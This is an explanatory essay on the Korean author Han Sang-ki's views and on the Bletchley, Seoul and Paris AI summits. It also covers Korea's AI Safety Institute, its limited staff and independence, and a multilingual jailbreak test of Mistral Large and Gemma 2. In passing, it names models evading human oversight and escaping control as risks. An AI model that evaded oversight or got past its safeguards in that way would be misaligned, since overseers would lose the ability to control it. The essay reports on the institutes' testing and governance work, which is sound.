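# Han Sang-ki on AI Safety Summits, Safety Institutes and Korea's Role in AI Governance

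## Who Han Sang-ki is and where his views are recorded

Han Sang-ki (한상기, also romanised as Sangki Han) is a South Korean technology analyst and author who writes about artificial intelligence and AI safety policy. He studied AI in the 1980s, and his publisher places him in the country's first generation of AI researchers. He made two books, *AI War* (2023) and its sequel *AI War 2.0* (2025), with Ha Jung-woo, an AI researcher who ran AI work at the Korean internet company Naver and later became a senior government official. Between the two books, governments held three international meetings on AI, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul and in Paris, and several set up public bodies to test AI models. Korea co-hosted the Seoul meeting and opened its own testing body.

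Han had known the AI field for longer than most commentators on these events. His publisher stresses that he lived through an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest fell after earlier promises failed. Few other biographical facts are available. It is plausible that he runs a firm named Tech Frontier (테크프론티어) and wrote a book on trustworthy AI (신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능), but no title page or byline has yet been found to confirm either. No column by him or press quotation naming him has so far been found on the summits or the safety institutes, though Korean newspapers may well have some.

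### Summits, institutes and Korea's part in them

An AI safety summit is a government-led international meeting on AI and its risks. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Ministers, heads of government, AI companies and a few researchers and civic groups attend, and the governments issue joint statements that are not legally binding. Later summits dropped the word "safety" from their names.

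Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, was one of ten academic and civil society groups at the Seoul summit in May 2024. By its account, the first session covered the results of the Bletchley summit. Existing safety institutes presented their work, and delegates discussed how countries could cooperate on testing and research. They also discussed the interim version of an international scientific report on advanced AI. Such summits also had critics. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) attacked Sunak's decision to interview Elon Musk at the time of the Bletchley meeting, arguing that Musk had ignored regulatory standards and his own safety engineers at Tesla and Twitter.

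The summits began with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. No fixed threshold defines it, and the frontier moves quickly. In *Toward a Safer Global AI Ecosystem and Digital Citizenship*, a slide presentation, Kim (2025), the head of Korea's AI Safety Institute, traces this movement through OpenAI's models. The first GPT, in June 2018, had 117 million parameters, the numbers set during training. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in February 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in June 2020. From GPT-4 onwards, the slide lists the number only as "undisclosed". Kim also reproduces a press interview in which the leadership of Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that Google had built a more powerful platform than ChatGPT and would not release it until it found a way to control the social and ethical risks. Together, the two slides make a decent case for outside testing, because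 companies had stopped publishing basic facts about their models and each company decided alone when a model was safe enough to release.

Governments soon looked beyond frontier AI. At Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union declared it imperative to "guard against the full spectrum of AI risks" (quoted in Shenk, 2024, *We Need to Talk... About AI Safety*), including risks from models already in use.

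AI safety institutes are the permanent counterpart to these meetings. They are government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, but they usually have no power to regulate, so they can report that a model is dangerous but not forbid its release. Some of their work is more modest and involves no contact with a model. For *AI Safety Forecast Report*, produced by the Korean institute's policy division, Jang, Choi and colleagues collected 125 major news articles from August to October 2025, picked out 232 keywords and mapped 849 links between them to see which ideas and actors dominated the debate. "Risk", "regulation" and "standard" were near the centre, as were the United States, China and the AI company Anthropic. This kind of monitoring is useful to officials who must follow the debate.

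Korea had several years of experience with AI policy before the first summits. The scholarly article *A Tough Balancing Act* recounts that the government announced a national AI strategy in 2019 and ethical standards in 2020, and that it helped shape international norms while strongly emphasizing promotion of the technology. *AI War* lists only four countries that had very large AI models in 2023: the United States, China, South Korea and Israel. It places Korea somewhere between sixth and tenth in the world in AI as a whole. Korea therefore has an interest in how other countries decide to test models, because its own companies will face the tests. Co-hosting a summit and running an institute let it influence those decisions. The same commercial interest also gives Korea a reason to keep the tests light, and its policy has had to accommodate both concerns.

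"Trustworthy AI", the subject of the book that may be Han's, is also an official term in Korea. The government's *Strategy to Realize Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* supports voluntary commitments by companies, builds up the institutions and technology behind them, and tries to raise public awareness. Kim Yun-myung (2024), in *AI 안전을 위한 규제와 거버넌스* ("Regulation and Governance for AI Safety"), defines safety as a policy goal, the protection of the public from harms that arise when people develop or use AI, and treats trust in AI as one of its social benefits. Kim also thinks it is time to move beyond voluntary ethics, and proposes liability without fault and a shift in the burden of proof as effective ways to secure safety. A Korean writer on trustworthy AI could therefore favour anything from company pledges to strict liability, so the term alone does not show which approach Han supports.

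### The *AI War* books

*AI War* came out on 17 July 2023, in the rush of publishing that followed ChatGPT. Its publisher describes the 360-page book as a dialogue in which Han asks the questions and Ha, then head of Naver's AI Innovation Center, answers them. The publisher says it paired them because the general public needed a more incisive questioner to dig into the subject and an expert who could reply properly. The publisher's opening description promises the "vivid voice" of Ha but doesn't mention Han, who appears only in the longer review further down.

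The conversation covers the history of AI, generative models, Korean industries from finance to farming, the country's standing in the world and Naver's own plans. Safety gets less attention, under headings about risk, opaque systems, and whether a call to stop AI development would really stop it. The worry that Korea will end up dependent on foreign platforms is more central. One passage contains a warning that OpenAI's plugins, which connected ChatGPT to other services, would become a "black hole" for personal data, and the conclusion that Korea must build a competitive ecosystem of its own. People now call this aim sovereign AI, meaning a country's ability to build and run advanced AI without depending on foreign companies.

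The book appeared more than three months before the Bletchley summit, so no one speaking in it could be judging any AI safety summit or the institutes that followed.

The 380-page *AI War 2.0* came out on 30 June 2025, after all three summits, and is much closer to the subject. The second chapter surveys national strategies and has headings on Britain's turn from safety to security and on the Paris summit. The fourth deals with risk and includes a section on how sophisticated safety inspections should become. The last chapter sets out a strategy for Korea and closes with sovereign AI. That term can easily suggest a plan to act alone, but the heading is about securing sovereign AI through international cooperation.

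The publisher credits the sequel to both Ha and "Dr. Han Sang-ki" but does not describe its format. It is probably another conversation. In one extract the speaker defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, as AI able to replace a whole organisation, and then stops to explain why he used the word "organization". People do that more in speech than in prose, but this is weak evidence, and it does not show whether Han was again asking the questions.

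Han may also have written a third book, *The Age of AGI*, published on 29 November 2024. Its title matches one linked to him, but the bookshop's description names no author. The 312-page book covers the debate over AGI, then alignment, the research problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and then policy. The policy part covers the European Union's AI law, President Biden's executive orders, the G7's Hiroshima process, and the Bletchley Declaration together with Britain's safety institute. No heading mentions Seoul, which is odd for a Korean book published six months after the Seoul summit. If a title page confirms Han as sole author, the book would be better evidence of his thinking than either dialogue, because there would be no second speaker whose views could be mistaken for his. But the publisher promises a "balanced introduction", so explaining the Bletchley Declaration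 there would not necessarily mean he endorses it.

### Whose words are whose

A signed column by Han would state his position, and a press quotation would give a fragment of it that a reporter chose to suit a story. A question he asks Ha is weaker evidence than either. It shows what concerned him or what he thought readers wanted to know, but not how he would answer it. Good interviewers also raise views they don't hold, to hear the response.

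The two dialogues present a more basic difficulty, because the extracts that the bookshop prints from them don't name the speaker. One passage in *AI War* recalls how genetic engineers met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed to halt research on recombinant DNA until guidelines existed. It then describes the 23 principles that AI experts announced at the same place in 2017 and the guidelines that OECD countries drew up afterwards. The speaker ends by asking whether anyone should check that current AI development follows those guidelines and complies with privacy law. This argument about international governance could be Han's or Ha's. The closing question suggests Han, but the speaker also explains the history, as the person answering does, and Ha could have ended an answer with a rhetorical question.

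The sequel, *AI War 2.0*, has a similar passage. The speaker discusses Anthropic's decision, with its Claude 4 model, to activate for the first time a stricter level of protection reserved for models that might help someone obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The speaker then predicts growing calls for governments or international organisations, instead of companies, to manage how people use such systems. Of all the extracts from the book, this one is closest to the reasoning behind safety institutes, but the speaker may not support the calls he predicts. The passage also can't be attributed to either man without the printed book, which would show who is speaking if it is a dialogue.

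The publisher's own description is also unclear about who proposed the sequel's national superintelligence research institute and new ministry for AI. In one place the publisher credits these proposals to "the author", meaning Ha, and further down to "the authors". Co-authorship shows only that Han put his name to a book containing the idea. The difference matters more than it would with most co-written books, because by the time the sequel appeared Ha was the senior presidential secretary for AI, and the publisher was advertising each of his remarks as a sign of where Korean policy was going. Readers can learn something about the government's intentions from a proposal by Ha, while the same proposal from Han would be outside advice.

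The chapter headings also need to be read with caution. Several in the sequel are questions, such as who will manage the risks of open-source AI that nobody can control. Han was the questioner in 2023, so these may well be things he asked, but editors often write headings. The English versions on the bookshop's pages also look like machine translation. Meta's Llama model appears as "Rama", and "large reasoning model" as "Grand Argument Model". These errors are easy to spot and do little harm, but the word "security" is ambiguous. Korean has one common word for national security (안보) and another for the protection of systems and data (보안), and the English heading "From AI Safety to Security" could be a translation of either. Readers would need the Korean text to tell whether the two men were discussing a shift from AI safety to defence policy or to protecting software from attack.

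## His reading of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits

Han's published views on the summits are essentially limited to Paris. The contents list of *AI War 2.0* doesn't mention Bletchley or Seoul, but the heading of its Paris section, "The Paris AI Action Summit Chooses Accelerated Competition Over AI Safety", implies a comparison with them. Han must think the earlier summits gave safety a higher priority, and the texts that governments signed there show how far this is true.

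### Bletchley, November 2023

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The United States and China both signed, which was probably the summit's main diplomatic achievement. The governments warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through deliberate misuse or because people lose control of systems that don't follow their intentions. They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

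The governments made modest commitments. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop domestic policies that could differ between countries. None committed to restricting a model or letting anyone else inspect one. Outside the declaration, Sunak announced a more practical step, that AI companies would give governments early access to their systems for testing, though Perrigo (2023) noted in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* that there were few details. China was not part of that arrangement.

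The summit also produced a scientific report on advanced AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to slides from Korea AISI, the Korean safety institute, 96 experts from about 30 countries worked on it, with Lee Kyoung-mu as the Korean member. The slides group the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, technical failure and effects on society as a whole. An interim version of the report came out before the Seoul summit, and the first full version in time for Paris. The report has lasted better than anything else that began at Bletchley. The British Embassy in Seoul hosted a presentation of the 2026 edition in May of that year, according to *‘2026 International AI Safety Report’ Presentation and Discussion Event Held*, an account by KDI, the Korean economic research institute that co-organised the event.

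Bletchley covered more than safety, however. The declaration opens by claiming that AI "presents enormous global opportunities", a line that Daum News' *AI Safety Summit adopts declaration on addressing AI risks* (2023) quoted for Korean readers, and it also covers fairness, privacy and bias. Korea's government also viewed the summit in terms of national competitiveness, and saw no conflict between being strong in AI and leading debates about its norms. In *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), South Korea's science ministry said that the meeting had reaffirmed the country's position as an AI "powerhouse", and that hosting the next one would make Korea a leader in those debates.

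### Seoul, May 2024

Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, partly online. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an explainer from the American think tank CSIS, calls it a "mini summit" and credits it with keeping up the momentum from Bletchley. The summit ran alongside another conference, the AI Global Forum, in the same place and with mostly the same people.

Governments issued two main texts. The leaders of ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States) and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration. They attached a statement of intent on the science of AI safety, which contained the plan for a network of safety institutes. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a separate statement. China signed neither text. The ministers went further than the Bletchley signatories by agreeing to work on identifying the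 thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards. Their examples included a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons and one that can evade human oversight.

Sixteen companies signed a separate set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, the Chinese company Zhipu, France's Mistral, and two Korean firms, Samsung Electronics and Naver. (Ha still worked for Naver at the time.) The commitments set out a procedure:

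1. A company assesses the risks of a model before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. It defines in advance the level of severe risk that it would consider intolerable without further safeguards.
3. It explains how it will keep the risk below that level.
4. If it can't, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

Each company promised to publish a framework of this kind by the next summit, in France. The promise was voluntary, and each company chose its own threshold, so a firm could set it very high and still comply. It was still the most specific commitment made at a summit up to then, because it had a deadline and outsiders could check whether each company had published a framework.

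The agenda widened at the same meeting, as the Korean government wanted. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) recalled that the Bletchley discussions had been about safety and welcomed the chance to expand the scope. According to Asia Business Daily, Park Sang-wook, the presidential office's chief of science and technology, told reporters beforehand that Korea would present three principles to the world: safety, innovation and inclusion. Innovation meant encouraging research, investment and the use of AI in industry, and inclusion meant sharing the benefits more widely, including with developing countries.

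Seoul's broader agenda did not push safety aside. The summit produced the company commitments, the work on thresholds and the plan for the institutes, all more concrete than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. It is still reasonable to worry that extra goals will take time from safety and that ministers will favour the easier ones, and the worry is stronger over a longer period. Once innovation had equal status with safety, a later host could put it first without changing the terms of the series. Nothing shows which of these views Han would take, and the Paris heading is not evidence that he regarded Seoul as the start of the decline.

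### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and called it the AI Action Summit. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* treats the new name as the clearest sign of a shift from "an exclusive focus on safety" to the adoption of AI. The focus was no longer exclusively on safety after Seoul, but the paper is right about the direction of the shift.

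About sixty countries and international bodies signed the final Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI, including China, India, Korea and the EU. They listed six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy
- innovation, without concentrating the market in a few companies
- good outcomes for jobs and the labour market
- sustainability
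- closer international coordination of governance

The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement, for different reasons. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities instead of its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address the harder questions about national security.

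The section in *AI War 2.0* appeared less than five months later. Only its heading and the publisher's review are available, so it is unclear whether the argument is Ha's or Han's. The publisher writes of a "paradoxical weakening of AI safety" after Paris. The paradox is presumably that governments relaxed just as more powerful systems came closer, since the same review says that AGI was approaching faster than expected. The phrase suggests that Ha, Han or both disapproved. But the section belongs to a chapter about a "war for AI supremacy", in a book that urges Korea to build data centres and a superintelligence institute, so the heading may be meant more to warn Korean readers that countries are competing for the lead in AI than to criticise the weakening of safety.

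An extract that probably comes from the same chapter gives some support to the second reading. The speaker argues that the United States has aimed for strong leadership in AI from Obama through to Trump's second term, and that Biden's government was only more cautious and more inclined to regulate. On this view, the United States changed its method at Paris but kept the same goal. This would also explain why the weakening began before the summit. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, three weeks before the delegates arrived in Paris.

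### Did Paris put competition first?

The heading describes the meeting well. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the audience that "the biggest risk could be missing out" (Axios, *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025). Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, also argued for acceleration in his speech, nine months after his company had signed the Seoul commitments. The European Commission announced a plan at the summit to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI, apparently the "300 trillion won" that the publisher of *AI War 2.0* counts among the moves in the global contest. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), published while the summit was still going on, reached much the same verdict as the book. Two commentaries from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, were also critical. *What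 Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes a turn to "boosterism", and *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* calls the event a successful fundraiser.

The statement's signatories, however, did not rank competition above safety, and most of their priorities have little to do with winning a race. The closest, on innovation, also includes a warning about market concentration. A government that wanted only to speed up would not have needed a text about digital divides and AI's energy use, and the government most openly in favour of speed did not sign it.

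The second half of the heading, about safety, fits the statement better. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and "noted" the voluntary commitments that companies had made. They did not repeat the warning about catastrophic harm or take up the thresholds that ministers had agreed in Seoul to work on. The treatment of the company commitments is the most telling part, because Paris was the deadline for the sixteen frameworks and several of the companies had not published one when the summit opened. Governments could easily have named those companies, or at least asked them for a date, but they did neither.

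eTrade for all, a partnership that promotes digital trade in developing countries, published the case for the opposite view. It accepts that the statement was more modest than its predecessors and lacked two key signatures, but calls the summit a success that brought clarity to the debate and rebalanced it towards innovation, the public good and a wider range of risks. There is something in this. The Paris statement had roughly twice as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration, and China was back after staying out of the Seoul texts. RUSI's "winter" commentary, although critical, also notes that participation in the earlier summits had been limited and that France modelled its own on the UN climate conferences. People who lose work to automation, or whose electricity supply has to be shared with a data centre, had more claim on the agenda in Paris than at Bletchley. France and its partners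 also launched Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest, with $400 million.

But the argument from numbers is weak, because a statement with fewer demands is easier to sign. The argument from present-day harms is stronger in principle, but Axios reported that the summit set out to tackle job losses and climate impacts and then largely celebrated AI's benefits. Delegates could also have addressed the ordinary risks without dropping the severe ones, as ministers in Seoul had covered both in a single statement.

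The heading in *AI War 2.0* is therefore about half right as an account of what governments agreed. Safety did lose its place in the text, but inclusion and sustainability replaced it, while competition dominated the speeches and investment announcements. The difference would matter to a Korean reader, because a country outside the two leading powers gains much more from a text about access and market concentration than from a race. The governments in Paris also disagreed about how to develop AI. According to USIP, an American institute for the study of conflict, the United States and China both favoured rapid development, one through private companies and the other through the state, while Europe wanted strong rules and India a middle way.

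### Britain's turn from safety to security

The same chapter of *AI War 2.0* has a section headed "The UK's AI strategy shifts from safety to security". The heading refers to the British government's decision, days after the Paris summit, to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the use of AI for serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Two Korean words translate as "security", and both would fit those risks.

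Britain had not given up on safety, although readers could easily take the heading to mean that it had. The renamed institute dropped the parts of the original agenda about fairness but kept its centre, cybersecurity and biotechnology, the fields that most worried governments in the Bletchley Declaration. Britain narrowed its agenda at almost the same time as France broadened the summit's. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophic risk could prefer the British change, even though both names lost the word "safety".

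Ha has since made his own position clearer. By October 2026 he was vice-chair of Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, which held a seminar on whether to slow AI development after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that AI could escape human control. iNews24 reported that he called acquiring safe frontier AI of its own a necessity for Korea, not a choice, if it was to become one of the world's top three AI powers. His statement treats safety as a quality of the model Korea should build and gives no reason to stop competing. It is evidence only of Ha's views, and doesn't establish what the book's section on Paris meant.

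### Delhi and the Manchester Compact

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It organised the programme around people, planet and progress, and made safe and trusted AI one of seven working themes, alongside subjects such as skills, science and access to computing power. This continued the direction set in Paris, with more emphasis on how developing countries could benefit from the technology. *AI War 2.0* came out eight months earlier, so its assessment of the summits does not cover New Delhi.

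Britain has since tried to return the discussion to human control of AI. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office published "We need to draw a line in the sand", in which Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The government plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

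Most of this would have been familiar at Bletchley, where governments had already named loss of control as a danger. Independent checks and the disclosure of incidents would go further than the Seoul commitments, which left each company to judge itself. The chosen forum, the G20, includes the United States, China, India and Korea, so Britain would need agreement from governments that have disagreed about AI at every summit since Seoul. Korea would take part from the start, as it did at Bletchley, but without the influence it had as co-host in Seoul.

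## Safety institutes and what Korea should contribute

Han is not known to have published his own proposals on Korea AISI, its staffing and independence, or what Korea could offer other countries. The closest material is the last chapter of *AI War 2.0*, which is mostly about building AI. The chapter's headings range from a national data centre and AI chips to defence and the organisation of government.

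One speaker in the extracts complains that almost all the best AI graduates of KAIST and Seoul National University go abroad after their doctorates, mostly to the United States, where pay, colleagues and access to computing power are better. According to another extract, Korea ranks third in the world for the number of computer vision papers, but few of them attract attention, partly because Korean teams do little to promote their results or release them as open source. Neither passage mentions safety, but a safety institute hires from the same pool as AI companies, and a Korean safety test won't bring Korea much influence if nobody abroad uses it.

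### Korea's AI Safety Institute

The Korean government formally announced its plan for an AI safety institute at the Seoul summit, according to Yoo, Noh and colleagues at Korea's Software Policy and Research Institute. Britain, the United States and Japan already had one. In *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024), a news report from the same week, the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said the institute would open inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory. As an example of the problem, he said that people can turn a language model into a medical device, a chatbot or a deepfake, and that someone has to tell the good uses from the bad.

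Korea AISI opened on 27 November 2024, with plans for about 30 staff. Its legal basis came later, with the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The Act allows the science minister to run a safety institute but does not make the institute a regulator. It also obliges companies whose models exceed a computing threshold to assess and reduce the risks. Kim Myung-joo, the head of the institute, told ZDNet Korea in *AI 위험은 이제 시작* ("AI Risks Are Only Beginning", 2026) that the institute supplies evidence about a model, and companies and the government decide whether to release it or restrict its functions.

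The Korea AI Safety Institute has a very long list of duties for its size. On its *Vision & Mission* page, it promises to classify risks, build an evaluation framework, support Korean companies and become a hub for the Asia-Pacific region. Its *AI Safety Policy* page adds responses to national security risks, a consulting service, impact assessments and an information system. Yet a ZDNet Korea headline in September 2026 put the number of people evaluating AI safety in Korea at only six. The headline probably refers to the institute's own evaluators, not everyone in the country who tests AI, but six people can't test many models in depth. Britain, by comparison, gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its institute.

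Independence is a harder problem than staffing. ETRI develops AI itself, and the science ministry promotes the industry and runs a contest to build a national AI model. Korea AISI did the safety evaluation for that contest. There is no sign that anyone pressured the evaluators, but a damning result would have embarrassed the ministry that supports them. A separate legal body with its own budget could more easily publish such a result.

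Kim told ZDNet Korea that by its second anniversary the institute had, besides the national contest, taken part in checks at the internet company Kakao and at the National Assembly before they put AI to use. It had also worked with a research body in Singapore to study the safety of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks, for instance by running programs or using outside services, instead of only answering questions. Kim considers the ability to look for weaknesses before a service launches the main achievement of the two years. That claim is fair for domestic systems, but none of his examples was a check of a leading American or Chinese model before its release.

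Kim says companies don't let the institute in simply because it wants to test something, and good methods are of limited use without a model to test. He wants to secure access through diplomacy and legislation while the institute improves its skills. He has also asked the government for a shielded test facility, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share. If an agent misbehaved during a test there, the damage could not spread to other systems.

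Such a facility would be expensive to run. A conventional test puts fixed questions to a model and scores the answers. To test an agent, evaluators have to build a simulated environment, give the agent tools and watch it work through a whole task. In a cyberattack test, they follow it from finding a weakness to breaking in and reaching the final target. The runs are long and evaluators have to repeat them, which raises computing costs. Kim doesn't think his institute can do all of this. He wants specialist private firms to take over particular fields, since someone who can judge whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals may know nothing about addiction among teenagers.

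The institute's other plans are closer to consumer protection. It hopes to open a portal early in 2027 where people can report harm from AI and get information or a referral to the responsible agency. On 12 November 2026, it and the ministry launched a group of 80 volunteers who report errors and dangerous cases. The institute checks these reports, uses them in its research and passes them on to the companies concerned. Kim argues for this because agents can harm people who never used them. He also wants agents to keep logs, so that investigators can tell whether the user's instruction or the system's own decision caused an accident. He wants a person to approve any step that is hard to undo, such as making a payment or deleting an important file.

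These are sensible proposals, and records of real accidents would be valuable to institutes that see models only in the laboratory. But handling complaints will leave a small staff less time for testing.

### How the international network tests a model

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which grew out of the Seoul summit, first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, a week before Korea's institute opened. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China was not among them. The members divided their work into three tracks:

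- the risks of synthetic content, such as deepfakes
- the testing of general-purpose models
- common principles for assessing the risks of advanced AI

Korea's largest early contribution was to the work on synthetic content, for which it pledged $7.2 million in research funding over four years. The testing track has produced the network's most concrete results, which are joint tests. These tests are mainly meant to find out whether several institutes using the same method get comparable results, rather than to pass or fail a model.

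The exercise most relevant to Korea looked at whether a model is as safe in other languages as it is in English. Singapore's institute led it, and the results came out in June 2025. It went roughly as follows:

1. The institutes chose two models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2. Both companies had published the models' trained parameters, so the testers could run them without special access.
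2. They assembled prompts designed to draw out harmful answers in five categories: violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards.
3. They translated the prompts, producing more than 6,000 new ones. The test covered ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.
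4. A second AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human speakers of the language reviewed answers as well.
5. The institutes compared the languages with one another, and the automated judgments with the human ones.

Korea took part, and Korean was one of the languages tested. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and they held up worst against jailbreaks. The automated judge was also less reliable in some languages than in others, so the institutes concluded that people still had to check its results. They also found that a literal translation isn't enough, because a prompt has to make sense in the culture where people would use it.

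The results support Kim's view that a good safety score in English does not establish how a model will behave in Korea. They also show that Korea can contribute testers who know the language and can tell when a translated threat sounds absurd, which a larger institute cannot easily supply for itself. The evidence is limited because the gap between languages was modest, both models are now old, and tests of published models don't show how companies' private models behave.

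The network has changed since then. The British institute put the word "security" in its name in February 2025, and four months later the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the American change as a break with regulation and also gave the centre the job of protecting American companies from burdensome rules abroad. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

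The two governments kept testing models but changed what they test for. According to ZDNet Korea, both now examine the latest Chinese models as well as those of their own companies, and CAISI has compared how well Chinese models and the best American ones find software flaws and write code to exploit them. The two largest institutes concentrate on threats to national security, while Korea AISI has kept "safety" in its name and is also concerned with addiction among teenagers. Its partners will therefore be more willing to share methods for cyberattack tests than for much of its other work. Korea also takes some risk in relying on a partner that examines foreign models partly to see how its own country is doing in the AI race.

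### Build first, lead on safety or slow down

The Korean government's main answer to this dependence is sovereign AI. Herald Business (헤럴드경제) describes an economic aim, offering the world an alternative to American and Chinese models, and a security aim, keeping sensitive national data from leaking abroad. The government promised the winners of its model contest more than 200 billion won for data, rented processors and staff. Naver Cloud, part of the company where Ha used to work, was eliminated in an early round.

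Ha has argued for such a programme since well before he joined the government. *AI War*, which its publisher presents mainly as his testimony, warned in 2023 that the world would split into those with very large AI models and those without. The sequel's publisher credits him with predicting that a country that builds AGI on its own will have more power than a nuclear state. At the October 2026 seminar, he called safe frontier AI a necessity and tied it to Korea's ambition to be irreplaceable in the global AI supply chain.

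The headline on the iNews24 report of that seminar adds that slowing down comes second. The report does not quote Ha saying this. Kim Sung-hoon, head of the AI company Upstage, which was competing in the national contest, made that argument. He said that if Korea slowed down alone, its lag behind the big foreign companies would become permanent and it would depend on them more. He argued that Korea should first acquire AI that can improve itself, and only then consider slowing down in line with the rest of the world.

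The first half of this argument is strong. Korea does not lead the field, so a pause there would hurt Korean companies considerably and barely change the global risk. The second half is much weaker. Self-improving AI is the technology that people who want to slow down fear most, so it is dangerous to obtain it before thinking about safeguards. If every country that is behind reasons this way, none of them will ever see a good time to stop.

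Others at the seminar were more cautious. Choi Dae-seon, who directs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, said that Korea's legal categories, which depend on how people use a system or how much computing went into it, could not keep up with such general and unpredictable models. Lee Han-ul of the security company Aim Intelligence wanted Korea to be able to evaluate and control models independently while it pursued international cooperation. Lee's position is compatible with Ha's but puts more emphasis on evaluation, which a country can become very good at without having built the best model.

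A more commercial version of this idea came up at a roundtable held by the Electronic Times later that month. Participants urged Korea to seek "moral leadership" in AI and to treat safety and trust as a selling point abroad instead of a regulatory burden. Kim Myung-joo wants to align Korea's tests with those of other major countries so that they accept Korean results. This would support that goal and spare companies from repeating much the same evaluation in every market, but it would work only if foreign governments believed the tests were strict. A country that exports safety has a long-term reason to be rigorous, though it may still be tempted to be lenient when testing its own products.

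Nicolas Miailhe would give Korea a diplomatic role. His Korea Times opinion piece, *Korea's role is essential in slowing down relentless global race in AI*, starts from the World Economic Forum at Davos in January 2026, where Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said they would welcome a slower pace. Hassabis thought this needed international collaboration, and Amodei said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Miailhe heard "helplessness" in this. But goodwill from Seoul would not make an agreement enforceable, because each side would need to know that the other had really slowed down. A broker would therefore have to offer a way to check this as well as a place to talk.

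Han is credited on a book that argues for sovereign AI through international cooperation, which puts him nearer to Ha than to Miailhe on whether Korea should build its own AI. His known statements don't show what he thinks of a slowdown, moral leadership or a stronger institute.

### Does influence require a frontier model?

These disagreements stem from a dispute about power. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body for frontier AI, provisionally called SAFA, which could start work around the end of 2026. ZDNet Korea expects it to cover how companies test their models and respond to accidents, and sees a pattern in which the owners of the technology write its rules. This happens because developers are the first to see a new ability in their models, and someone then has to decide what to test for and how to measure it. By the time outsiders get involved, with less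 information, a method already exists.

Kim largely accepts this. He told the same outlet that Korea must quickly acquire both frontier technology and the ability to evaluate it if it wants a role in international governance. He wants Korea to take part in discussing restrictions on AI rather than merely have to live with them.

*AI 위험 검증하는 나라로* ("Towards a Country That Verifies AI Risks", 2026), also from ZDNet Korea, makes the opposing case. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the Korean company ThinkforBL, compares AI standards to the blood pressure at which doctors begin treatment. Setting that number required a great deal of clinical experience, and Park expects AI standards to require similar practical experience. In Park's view, a country that tests standards in real factories and public services, and reports what fails, will carry more weight than one that only adopts them. Jeon Jong-hong, a standards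 researcher at ETRI, makes a different point, that a standard gets its authority from a public process and agreement, not from a company calling its document a standard.

Park's analogy works well for common failures. If a hospital's AI system gives bad advice in one case in a thousand, a country where many hospitals use it will find out, whoever built the model. The analogy works badly for rare and very severe risks, because nobody can gather clinical experience of models that help people make biological weapons, or wait for enough cases of lost control to set a threshold. For these risks, evaluators need the model before release and a safe place to test it, and Korea AISI still lacks both.

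Britain is the best evidence that a government can get them without a national champion. Kim considers it the most advanced country in frontier testing, and says his own institute has spent two years trying to catch up. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns it. Britain's influence came from an early start in November 2023, plenty of money, and repeated tests of frontier models in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Singapore, which has no leading model either, shaped the method of the multilingual test by organising it. So a country doesn't seem to need a leading developer of its own to influence how institutes test. But neither country's institute can stop a release, so their influence over testing doesn't give them the same influence over what companies must do with the results.

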